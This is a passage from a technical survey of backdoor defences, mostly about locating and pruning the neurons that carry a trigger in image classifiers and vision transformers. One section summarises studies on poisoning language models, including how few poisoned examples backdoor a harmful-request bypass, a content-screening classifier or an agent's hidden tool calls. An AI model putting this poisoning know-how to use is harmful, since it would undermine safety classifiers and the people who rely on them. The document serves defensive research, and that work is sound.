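Because the experimenters had planted the backdoors, they could check the reconstruction against the true trigger-activated change. They ranked the last layer's neurons by the true change and by each method's score, then measured what share of the true top $K$% also appeared in the method's top $K$%. Small values of $K$ are the most informative, since any two rankings agree completely when $K$ is 100. If a layer has 512 neurons, the true top 5% is about 26 neurons, and only one or two of them would also be in the top 5% of a random ranking.

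RNP was the most consistent of the earlier methods. Its overlap at small $K$ was high on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but low on Tiny-ImageNet. The reconstructed change had high overlap at small $K$ on all three datasets and identified the neurons more accurately overall than the earlier methods. The comparison somewhat favours the reconstructed change because it was designed for this one layer, while ANP and RNP search the whole network and may find the backdoor further forward.

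#### From the ranking to the repair

A good match with the true response doesn't guarantee that removing the neurons will stop the attack. The next table gives the average success of the six attacks after each repair, with 5% of the training data as the clean set.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6% | 65.4% | 33.4% |
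| ANP | 49.3% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| RNP | 62.7% | 14.5% | 11.2% |
| Removing neurons by reconstructed change | 46.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Retraining with the reconstructed change | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Removing neurons ranked by their reconstructed change left almost half of the attack success on CIFAR-10. Further training on clean images didn't help there, and the sticker attack's success rate rose from 38% back to 100%. The overlap measures how well the ranking does on the response test, not the removal test.

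In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed neurons from backdoored ResNet-18 networks one at a time and measured the loss on clean images and on triggered images labelled with the target class. Some were hybrid neurons that support both the ordinary task and the backdoor. This is one reason why removal can fail, since no cut-off is entirely satisfactory. Most backdoor neurons also had larger weights than clean neurons of similar importance to the ordinary task. This supports the guess that Chan and Ong based on a toy network, although some advanced attacks produce backdoor neurons with small weights.

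Iwahana and colleagues therefore keep all the neurons and retrain the network to resist the change. With $p$ as the flagged label, they minimise

$$L(f(x),\,y) + \beta\,L(h(g(x)+s_p),\,y)$$

on the clean set. The second term teaches the network to give the correct label even when something shifts its last layer in the direction of the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2% on CIFAR-10, from 94.2% to 93.9% on GTSRB and from 62.2% to 58.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

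The retraining depends little on finding the right label. When they used the change for a randomly chosen label at each step, average attack success was still below 5% on all three datasets. The main drawback was lower clean accuracy, which was 53.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. SAU, which retrains the network without looking for backdoor neurons, reduced attack success to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on GTSRB, with clean accuracy one to two points lower than theirs. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the signature neurons.

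ANP and RNP also do much worse in the table than in their own papers. In both papers, the blended-picture attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds less than 1% of the time after the repair, but in the rerun it still succeeded 91% of the time after ANP and 89% after RNP. The rerun used a different blended picture and different settings. For RNP, it used one fixed cut-off per dataset instead of adjusting the cut-off to each network, and clean accuracy barely changed, which suggests that too few neurons were removed. Fine-pruning also removed only 20% of neurons in the rerun, far less than the original experiments had needed. A user who doesn't know the attack can't tune these settings against it, so the rerun's results may be closer to what they should expect.

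| Method | Assumption about the signature neurons | Clean data in the main tests | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Quiet on clean inputs | A held-out validation set | Removes mostly idle neurons and misses those that clean inputs also use |
| ABS | One neuron can force the target label | One image per label | Mistakes strong natural features for triggers |
| ANP | Small weight changes activate them | 500 images | Flags ordinary neurons when the changes are too strong |
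| BAN | Small weight changes activate them, and their effect is separable in the last layer | A small clean set | Detects a backdoor without ranking neurons |
| RNP | They survive when the network unlearns clean images | 500 images | Removes useful neurons after too much unlearning |
| Reconstructed change | The smallest change that forces the target label resembles the trigger's effect | 5% of the training data | Assumes a single target label, and removing the top neurons often leaves the backdoor working |

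## How the amount of data changes which neurons are found

The searches in the previous section used between ten and several thousand clean images. The number of clean images is one of three amounts of data that can affect the result, and "dataset size" can mean any of them.

| Amount of data | What it can change |
|---|---|
| The training set and the number of poisoned examples in it | Whether the network learns the backdoor, and possibly which neurons carry it |
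| The pairs of inputs, with and without the trigger, that an experimenter uses to score neurons | How much chance affects the ranking |
| The clean set for searching or repairing a finished network | How well the search separates signature neurons from neurons that ordinary inputs need |

A different training set produces a different network, which may have different signature neurons. Extra input pairs or clean images only help find the signature neurons that a given network already has.

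### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

The number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate are easy to confuse. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* used 250 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, a rate of 0.5%. In a set of 500,000, the same 250 images would be 0.05%, and keeping the rate at 0.5% would require 2,500. An experimenter who enlarges the training set at a fixed rate therefore also adds poisoned examples, and can't tell which of the two changes mattered.

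For language models, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

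The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, although these documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor.

Model size and the amount of text grew together in this comparison, so the extra clean text could have made the backdoor harder to learn while the larger model size made it easier. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Training curves published by Anthropic, which ran the study with two British institutes, show that the backdoor appeared in the smallest model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much text the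 model read. In the two largest models, it began to appear after about 100 to 125. The test at a fixed model size covers only a fourfold range of data, but it supports the same conclusion.

Gibberish isn't one chosen output, so this is a loose example of a targeted backdoor. In a closer example, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples behind a single weight update, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This would also explain why the rate matters so little, since clean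 batches in between don't reduce the number of poisoned updates. But continued training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the German backdoor with a success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

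$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the training set. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The exact form deserves little trust, because other formulas could fit the same results. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, made a much larger difference. In tests with 1,000 examples, lowering it raised the number that GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 20 to 90.

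*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a classifier stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. The classifier, which screens chatbot requests for harmful content, was fine-tuned on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. The poisoned examples were harmful requests that began with a trigger phrase containing a password and were labeled "harmless". At all three sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of about 100%, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.4% to 0.1%.

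The number rose to 256 when Bowers and colleagues added an equal number of harmful requests with a slightly wrong trigger and the correct label, because the classifier then had to recognise the exact phrase instead of anything similar. They also used such near-misses when training Anthropic's internal classifier, where 32 poisoned examples gave a 67% success rate and 128 gave 100%, in one training run each.

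*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its software tools. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly installed the backdoor. Even a training set that was 49% poisoned failed when it had too few poisoned examples. The number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so these runs are a narrow test of the effect of dataset size. The threshold is far above the 32 examples that sufficed for the classifier, so the number needed is "near-constant" only for a given behaviour, model and training procedure.

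Image classifiers may not follow the same rule, since they usually see every training image many times. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and found that trigger size influenced the attack's success more than the poisoning rate did. They measured the poisoning rate as a share of each dataset, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of poisoned images.

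The theory of Seddik and Seddik predicts a weak dependence on dataset size, so it doesn't quite predict a constant number of poisoned examples either. In their single-neuron model, a smaller poisoned fraction requires a stronger trigger. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger has to become about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their trigger. Seddik and Seddik nevertheless call their theory consistent with the near-constant number. The theory also describes a neuron that has already reached the lowest possible loss, so it doesn't include the number of weight updates.

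These experiments measured whether the backdoor worked but didn't identify which neurons carried it. If one language model was trained on 20 times as much text as another, the two could have the same attack success rate and still carry the backdoor in quite different neurons.

### Fewer poisoned examples can make the neurons harder to separate

Li and colleagues, who developed RNP, provide more direct evidence from image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a sticker as the trigger and varied the number of poisoned images. They then looked for the signature neurons using two of the searches from the previous section, each with 500 clean images. ANP looks for neurons that small weight changes can activate, and RNP looks for those that stand out after the network has unlearned its ordinary task.

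| Poisoned images | Attack success before | After ANP: attack success / clean accuracy | After RNP: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.5% / 91.6% | 0.2% / 92.2% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 1.6% / 78.8% | 0.3% / 90.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 75.8% / 59.4% | 5.3% / 84.8% |
| 250 | 99.2% | 0% / 14.4% | 0% / 56.3% |

(Li and colleagues label the last row 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.)

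Before the removal, all four networks performed nearly the same, with a backdoor that worked almost perfectly and clean accuracy between 92% and 94%. Yet with 500 poisoned images, ANP removed enough useful neurons to reduce clean accuracy by a third and still left most of the backdoor in place. The 0% in the last row doesn't show a successful removal, because that network classifies only 14% of ordinary images correctly, which is close to guessing.

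Li and colleagues suspect that backdoor neurons are better hidden among ordinary ones when there is little poisoned data. This is plausible, because a network that sees few poisoned images may reuse existing neurons instead of forming dedicated ones. But the neurons could also be equally distinct in all four networks and harder for these two methods to detect with little poisoned data. Li and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could have distinguished the two explanations by measuring the trigger-activated change in each network, but they don't report doing so.

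An experiment in *BAN* supports the first explanation, at least for the last layer. The activations outside the method's mask are meant to lead away from the correct label, so they should classify clean images badly. With a sticker attack on CIFAR-10, their loss on clean images was 2.06 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 0.35 at 5% and 0.17 at 1%. At the lower rates, these activations still led to the correct label, so the mask hadn't isolated a distinct group of backdoor activations. The attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time at every rate.

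The loss kept rising, reaching 4.27 at the 50% rate, but some of that increase may have occurred because the network had become much worse at classifying clean images. Worse classification can hardly explain the sixfold jump in loss between the 5% and 10% rates, where clean accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The repair in *BAN* retrains the network instead of removing neurons, and it reduced attack success to below 4% at every rate, so it evidently doesn't depend on a clear separation.

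More poisoned data can help some defences and hinder others. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, the data-free pruning method of Zheng and colleagues had more difficulty at higher poisoning rates, while fine-tuning on clean images did better at a high rate. The proposed reason is that fine-tuning had more errors to correct at the high rate, which has little to do with locating neurons. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so training on them had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it more.

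The number of poisoned examples can also influence which trigger an attacker should choose. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tests backdoors in models that learn to match images with captions. With fewer than about 300 poisoned images in a training set of three million, the attack worked better if the trigger patch was always in the same place, but with more poisoned images, random positions worked better. The two kinds of trigger probably require different detectors, as they did in the digit and traffic-sign networks of *BadNets*.

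All the neuron-search experiments kept the training set at a fixed size, so the number of poisoned images and the poisoning rate changed together. They don't show how 250 poisoned images among 500,000 would compare with 250 among 50,000.

### How many input pairs a stable ranking needs

Once the network is fixed, the experimenter has to estimate each neuron's response from a limited number of inputs. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and the trigger raises the activation of one of them by 1.0 on average but has no average effect on the other 511. For every neuron, the change has a standard deviation of 2.0 across input pairs. The experimenter averages each neuron's signed changes over $N$ pairs and ranks the neurons by the absolute value of this average.

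The average for a single neuron has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{2.0}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

An unaffected neuron's average is usually within two standard errors of zero, but among 511 such neurons, some will be further away by chance. If the averages follow a bell curve and the neurons' errors are independent, the average furthest from zero is typically about 3.25 standard errors away.

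| Input pairs | Standard error | Typical largest chance average | Probability that the true neuron ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Almost 100% |

With 25 pairs, some irrelevant neuron usually ranks above the true one. At about 42 pairs, the largest average change that any irrelevant neuron shows by chance typically equals the true neuron's change of 1.0, and with more pairs the true neuron usually ranks first. A neuron with half the response would need four times as many pairs. The number of neurons searched matters much less, since searching 4,800 neurons, roughly the number in a ResNet-18, raises this threshold only from 42 pairs to about 59.

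Real neurons aren't independent, because many in the same layer respond to the same features. This usually makes the largest average that arises by chance somewhat smaller, but false candidates tend to appear in groups and can be mistaken for a cluster of signature neurons. The pairs also have to be independent. Twenty crops of each of 20 photographs make 400 pairs, but they may provide little more information than 20 pairs would.

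The absolute form $T_k$ needs more data in this example because random variation doesn't cancel out. If the changes follow a bell curve, $T_k$ tends towards 1.60 for the unaffected neurons and 1.79 for the true one. This gap is about a fifth of the gap between the signed averages, and the true neuron needs roughly 350 pairs just to match the largest chance value.

When a trainer ranks neurons by comparing flagged examples with others, the number of poisoned examples limits the ranking's precision. With 512 neurons, 250 correctly flagged examples and a much larger comparison group, the largest difference expected by chance is about 0.2 standard deviations of a neuron's activation. With only 32 flagged examples, it is almost 0.6. So an attack that needs only a few dozen poisoned examples leaves the trainer with little data for finding weak signature neurons, even if all of those examples are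 flagged.

An experimenter can check the stability of a ranking without knowing the true neurons by splitting the pairs into two halves, ranking the neurons on each half, and measuring how much the top-ranked neurons overlap. Iwahana and colleagues use the same measure to compare search methods. If the two top-5% lists overlap no more than random lists would, the ranking is mostly noise. A high overlap shows that there are enough pairs, but it doesn't confirm that the neurons carry the backdoor, because a neuron that responds to any yellow sticker will rank high in both halves however many pairs there are.

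### How many clean images a search needs

A user without the trigger must rely on the clean set to identify which neurons the ordinary task needs. Wu and Wang repeated their ANP experiments with 50, 500 and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives averages over six attacks, with five runs each. Before any repair, average attack success was 97.6% and clean accuracy was 94.0%.

| Clean images | ANP: attack success / clean accuracy | Fine-pruning: attack success / clean accuracy | Fine-tuning alone: attack success / clean accuracy |
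|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1% / 87.5% | 34.2% / 90.4% | 43.6% / 88.9% |
| 500 | 1.2% / 92.5% | 21.3% / 92.0% | 12.4% / 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% / 93.5% | 2.2% / 86.7% | 2.1% / 87.1% |

ANP disabled the backdoor about equally well with all three clean sets. The extra images mainly preserved clean accuracy. This suggests that even 50 images were enough for ANP to remove the backdoor neurons, but not enough for it to spare all the useful ones. For example, it may remove a neuron that detects antlers if only a few of the 50 images show deer.

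Wu and Wang write that ANP always keeps attack success below 5% with 50 images, but they report an average of 5.7% for the blended-picture attack, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points between runs. For the sticker attack, the success rate and its standard deviation are identical with 50 and 500 images, which may be a copying error.

RNP behaved differently when Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks with 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 clean images. For most attacks, more images lowered the attack success rate further. But clean accuracy also fell, particularly for a clean-label attack and for one whose trigger varies from image to image, where it dropped from nearly 90% to less than 30% with 5,000 images. Li and colleagues suggest that the triggers of these two attacks cover the whole image and resemble ordinary features, so unlearning with more clean data makes RNP more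 likely to remove useful neurons.

A simpler reason may be that RNP sets its limits in epochs, and an epoch on a larger clean set contains more weight updates. The implementation uses batches of 128 images and at most 20 epochs of unlearning, which gives the following numbers.

| Clean images | Updates per epoch | Updates in 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 40 |
| 500 | 4 | 80 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 400 |
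| 5,000 | 40 | 800 |

Too much unlearning is known to harm RNP. When Li and colleagues extended the unlearning from 10 to 15 epochs in another experiment, clean accuracy declined substantially for four of five attacks, and attack success didn't fall any further. If this experiment used their standard 500 images, the extension added only 20 updates, half as many as a single epoch on 5,000 images. ANP's results also fit this explanation. Wu and Wang fixed the number of updates at 2,000 for every clean set, and clean accuracy rose with more data.

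However, RNP is supposed to stop unlearning when accuracy on the clean set falls to 10%. If the program checks accuracy after every update, a larger set causes little extra unlearning. If it checks only at the end of each epoch, unlearning can overshoot by up to 39 updates with 5,000 images, or 3 with 500. Li and colleagues don't state how often they checked accuracy, or whether they used this rule when they varied the size of the clean set.

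Even without a stopping rule, extra unlearning wouldn't fully explain the pattern, because all five attacks would have received the same number of updates, but accuracy fell mainly for two of them. The recovery step also lasts 20 epochs, so the masks that decide which neurons to remove get ten times as many updates with 5,000 images as with 500, which could push more masks below the cut-off. The cut-off is another possible cause. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues stopped removing neurons once accuracy had fallen by about two percentage points. That rule could hardly have produced 30% accuracy, so they presumably used a different one here.

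Wu and Wang's fine-tuning results are another reason to think that the number of updates isn't the only cause. Fine-tuning also used 2,000 updates throughout, yet clean accuracy was lower with 5,000 images than with 500 for all six attacks. Wu and Wang suggest that a network quickly fits a small set and then hardly changes, while a larger set keeps changing it. It isn't clear that this explanation applies to RNP, which raises the loss during unlearning instead of lowering it.

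The extra updates therefore probably contributed to the collapse, but the published results can't separate their effect from that of the extra data. Repeating the experiment with the same cut-off rule and the same number of unlearning and recovery updates for every clean set would separate the two. Until someone does this, the drop to 30% is poor evidence that more clean images make signature neurons harder to find. A user of RNP who has 5,000 clean images should still limit the number of updates, or use only 500 of the images.

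### Does a larger training set change the neurons?

No published study appears to have compared the signature neurons of networks trained on different amounts of data. The closest experiments keep the size of the training set fixed and vary the poisoning rate. They include the experiments above and a comparison of layers in vision transformers, which the next section covers.

A direct test would need at least three kinds of network:

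| Training images | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.05% |
| 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.5% |

Comparing the two networks trained with 250 poisoned images would isolate the effect of adding clean data, and comparing the two trained on large datasets would isolate the effect of adding poisoned examples. The experimenter would have to score the neurons in all the networks with the same, sufficiently large set of input pairs, so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for an effect of training size.

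Each kind of network would also need several training runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained networks on the same data with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their measure of trigger-activated change varied by about 17% from seed to seed. With that much variation and five runs per condition, a difference of less than about 20% between two training sizes could easily be chance. The success rate of one image-warping attack ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The experimenter should therefore compare networks with similar success rates, or a weakly learned backdoor could be mistaken for one that uses different neurons.

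The overlap measure of Iwahana and colleagues doesn't work directly here, because the channels of separately trained networks may not correspond. The experimenter could first match neurons across networks that respond alike to the same clean images. A simpler option would be to record which layers contain the strongest responses and how many neurons must be removed to disable the backdoor.

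## Checking that the neurons found carry the backdoor

Every search ends with a list of candidate neurons. Testing whether they carry the backdoor requires changing them and measuring how the attack's success rate changes. This requires inputs with the trigger, so a user with only clean images can measure how much accuracy on those images drops when the neurons are removed, but can't tell whether the removal weakens the attack.

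### Removing the candidates

The experimenter switches off all the candidate neurons together and measures three things: the attack success rate, the clean accuracy and the recovered accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive their original label. Suppose attack success falls from 98% to 2%. If recovered accuracy rises to 90%, the candidates carried most of the trigger's effect, and the rest of the network can still recognise the images. If it rises only to 40%, the attack has failed, but the network still gives the remaining 58% of triggered images a wrong label other than the target. In *BackdoorBench*, such errors were more common on datasets with more labels, so an experimenter should compare recovered accuracy with clean accuracy on the same dataset.

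Clean accuracy needs to be measured separately for each class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) to a CIFAR-100 network with a sticker backdoor. Attack success fell to 5.7% and overall clean accuracy dropped by only 1.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the target class dropped by 52 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so a 52-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by about half a point.

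A loss like this suggests that the list contains neurons like A, which supports label 0 with or without the trigger in the three-neuron example at the start. However, in 36 of Song and colleagues' 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class was not the worst affected in any run.

The backdoor can also return after neurons are removed. When Iwahana and colleagues removed neurons and then trained on clean images, the sticker attack recovered completely. An experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement after a short round of clean training. If the attack comes back, the removal only weakened it, and other neurons could still pass on the trigger's effect.

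### Comparing with random neurons

Removing 100 neurons may stop the attack simply because it damages the network. A control experiment removes the same number of random neurons from the same layers, preferably ones about as active on clean images as the candidates. If attack success stays near 98% after the random removal but drops to 2% after the candidates are removed, the choice of neurons mattered. If both removals stop the attack, the backdoor is fragile, but its location is still unknown.

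Comparing the listed neurons with one random set isn't enough, because that set may happen to include an important neuron. With 19 random sets, a list no better than chance would have the strongest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes random pruning as a comparison in its tests on language models, but it prunes individual weights instead of neurons.

The response test needs this control too, since Shan and colleagues could detect a planted trigger from randomly drawn neurons.

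### Activating the candidates on clean inputs

Removing the candidate neurons shows whether the attack depends on them. To test whether they are enough to cause it, the experimenter runs clean images through the network, sets the candidates to the values they have when the trigger is present, and counts how often the target label appears. In the three-neuron example, this distinguishes A from the trigger detectors. Setting A to its triggered value changes nothing, because its activation is the same with and without the trigger. Setting B alone to its triggered value raises the score for label 0 from 4 to 6.5, above the correct label's 6. B is therefore enough to change the prediction, even though removing B alone didn't stop the attack.

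The experimenter can also make the reverse change, taking a triggered image and resetting the candidates to their normal values instead of switching them off. This matters for neurons that help the attack by becoming less active, like D in the four-neuron example. The table shows the target score in that example after each change. The target competes with one label whose score is fixed at 3, so the network gives the target label when its score is above 3.

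| Neurons changed | Triggered image, set to zero | Triggered image, reset to clean values | Clean image, set to triggered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 3.81 | −0.72 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.56 |
| C | 3.81 | 3.81 | −0.72 |
| D | 4.41 | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 1.05 | −0.67 | 3.76 |

Switching off neuron D strengthens the attack, but resetting it to its clean value stops the attack. On clean images, neurons A and D can produce the target label together but not alone. An experimenter who tested neurons only one at a time, or only by switching them off, would misjudge D's role in the backdoor.

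Candidate neurons should be set to the activations that the trigger produces in them, because ordinary feature detectors can also force the target label when set to extreme values. Random neurons, set to the values they take when the trigger is present, again serve as a control.

If removing the identified neurons stops the attack but activating them doesn't cause it, they include a necessary part of the route from trigger to output, but the rest of the route is missing. If activating them causes the attack but removing them doesn't stop it, this suggests that the trigger has more than one route to the output.

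### Repeating with new inputs and new networks

Researchers should test the candidate neurons on different images from those used to select them. Otherwise, neurons that ranked high by chance on the first set will seem more important than they are.

New training runs test whether the result holds beyond a single network. Each run should use new starting weights and a new random choice of images to poison, because *BackdoorBench* attributes large fluctuations in attack success to that choice. The neurons will have different positions in each network, so the experimenter repeats the whole search and compares the size of the effects. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which covers networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, the two largest drops in attack success after pruning were 25 and 28 percentage points, but their standard errors were 14 and 27, so the drops could easily be due to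 differences between seeds.

At least one of the new networks should have no backdoor. If the search returns a convincing list of neurons from a clean network, it has probably found ordinary features. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

All these checks treat the neuron as the natural unit. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to directions in a model's internal representations. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch, called a token, by a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard ViT-B/16 model. An extra summary token collects information from the whole image, and the network bases its answer on this token. Each layer takes these lists as input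 and adds its output to them.

The study uses pairs of images, $x$ without the trigger and $x_t$ with it. For layer $l$, it averages the difference between their activations over $N$ pairs:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)}\left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

Each entry of $r^l$ is the signed trigger-activated change of one neuron. The new step is to treat all these changes together as a single direction in activation space. Karayalçin and colleagues calculated this direction once for the summary token alone and once for all tokens together.

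They tested the direction in two ways. The first was steering. They added $r^l$ to the activations of clean images and counted how many received the target label, then subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many received their original label. These steps correspond to the activation and reset checks above, but use a direction instead of a list of neurons.

The other test changes the network permanently. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the weights $W$ of the embedding layer and of every matrix that writes to the tokens by

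$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W.$$

The product $\hat r^\top W$ measures how much the weights write along $\hat r$, and the formula subtracts that part. In a layer with two neurons and $\hat r = (0.8,\,0.6)$, an output of $(5,\,0)$ has a component of 4 along $\hat r$. Subtracting $4\hat r$ leaves $(1.8,\,-2.4)$, which has no component along $\hat r$, although both neurons remain active.

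The networks came from the *BackdoorBench* collection and had poisoning rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. The averages cover the 33 models whose initial attack success was at least 90%. The steering figures are for all tokens.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Clean images steered to the target | Triggered images steered back | Attack success after weight change | Clean accuracy before / after |
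|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 70.6% | 0.3% | 95.4 / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 39.5% | 15.9% | 78.6 / 78.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 70.7 / 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 6.7% | 82.8 / 82.0% |

Steering the summary token alone worked less well, with averages of 67.6% for clean images and 21.3% for triggered ones. The weight change raised average recovered accuracy from 2.1% to 64.7%, well below the clean accuracy of 82.0%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the image. They calculated the direction on training images, and it also worked on new test images.

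The weight change failed on one attack, which blends a second picture into CIFAR-100 images. With 5% of the training set poisoned, attack success fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. This attack accounts for most of the 15.9% average on CIFAR-100, because the success rate of every other attack fell below 5%. The blended picture covers the whole image, so the network has to detect a different part of it in each patch, and one direction may not capture all these detectors. That can't be the full explanation, because the weight change removed the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10.

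Overall clean accuracy hides a cost here as well. The study also gives the recall for a single class, evidently the target class, which is the share of its clean images that the network still recognises. These are the results for four attacks on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Attack | Attack success before / after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before / after | Target-class recall before / after |
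|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 99.5 / 53.9% | 22.8% | 82.5 / 81.9% | 92 / 81% |
| Trigger varies by image (SSBA) | 98.0 / 0.1% | 73.6% | 82.3 / 82.8% | 89 / 74% |
| Reduced colours (BPP) | 98.2 / 0.0% | 64.0% | 71.9 / 71.7% | 73 / 38% |
| Fixed patch (TrojanNN) | 99.7 / 0.0% | 55.7% | 83.1 / 81.6% | 90 / 0% |

For SSBA, the evidence is strong, because the network still recognises most genuine images of the target class but almost never gives that label to triggered ones. For TrojanNN, the network no longer recognises any genuine image of the target class, so we can learn little about the trigger from an attack success rate of 0%. The direction probably included the network's general evidence for the target label, which would make it equivalent to neuron A.

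#### Where the direction appears

Steering at each layer shows where the network represents the trigger. For fixed patches and blended pictures, steering all tokens works best in the earliest layers, before the network has combined information from different patches. Steering the summary token has almost no effect in those layers, but its effect rises sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that depends on the attack. Faint triggers such as SSBA, BPP and image warping reach the summary token earlier than fixed ones, probably because each token can detect them separately.

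For a given attack, the pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. With SSBA, the effect on the summary token began to rise at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Raising the share of poisoned images from 5% to 10% hardly changed the curves. At 1%, they looked slightly different, but some of those attacks had not fully succeeded. Two other vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same contrast between a sticker and a warped image. These results suggest that the type of trigger affects the location of the backdoor more than the amount of poisoned data does, at least within this range.

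#### The trigger must be known

Forming the pairs of images that define $r^l$ requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as an analysis rather than a defence. They also propose a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It looks for labels whose output weights align unusually well with the weights of early layers. The detector easily caught the warping and BPP attacks, often gave borderline results for SSBA and failed on patches such as TrojanNN.

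### Neurons or directions

A direction can combine many neurons, none of which stands out. Suppose the trigger raises each of a token's 768 numbers by 0.1, and each number varies independently between clean images with a standard deviation of 1. Every neuron then shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Along the direction, the shifts add up to

$$0.1\times\sqrt{768}\approx 2.8$$

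standard deviations, which is easy to notice. Removing 5% of the neurons would reduce the shift only to 2.7. For such a backdoor, a list of signature neurons would be the wrong description, however well the search worked.

In a transformer, a feature is likely to be spread across several neurons, because all the layers write to the same lists of numbers and can read any combination of entries. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore call the search for a set of backdoor neurons "less principled" in these models.

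However, the study tests only directions, so its results don't rule out the possibility that individual neurons are responsible for the behavior. If almost all of $\hat r$ lay in one entry, the weight change would amount to switching off that neuron and would work just as well. Deciding between the two descriptions would require removing the neurons with the largest entries and comparing the effect with that of removing the whole direction.

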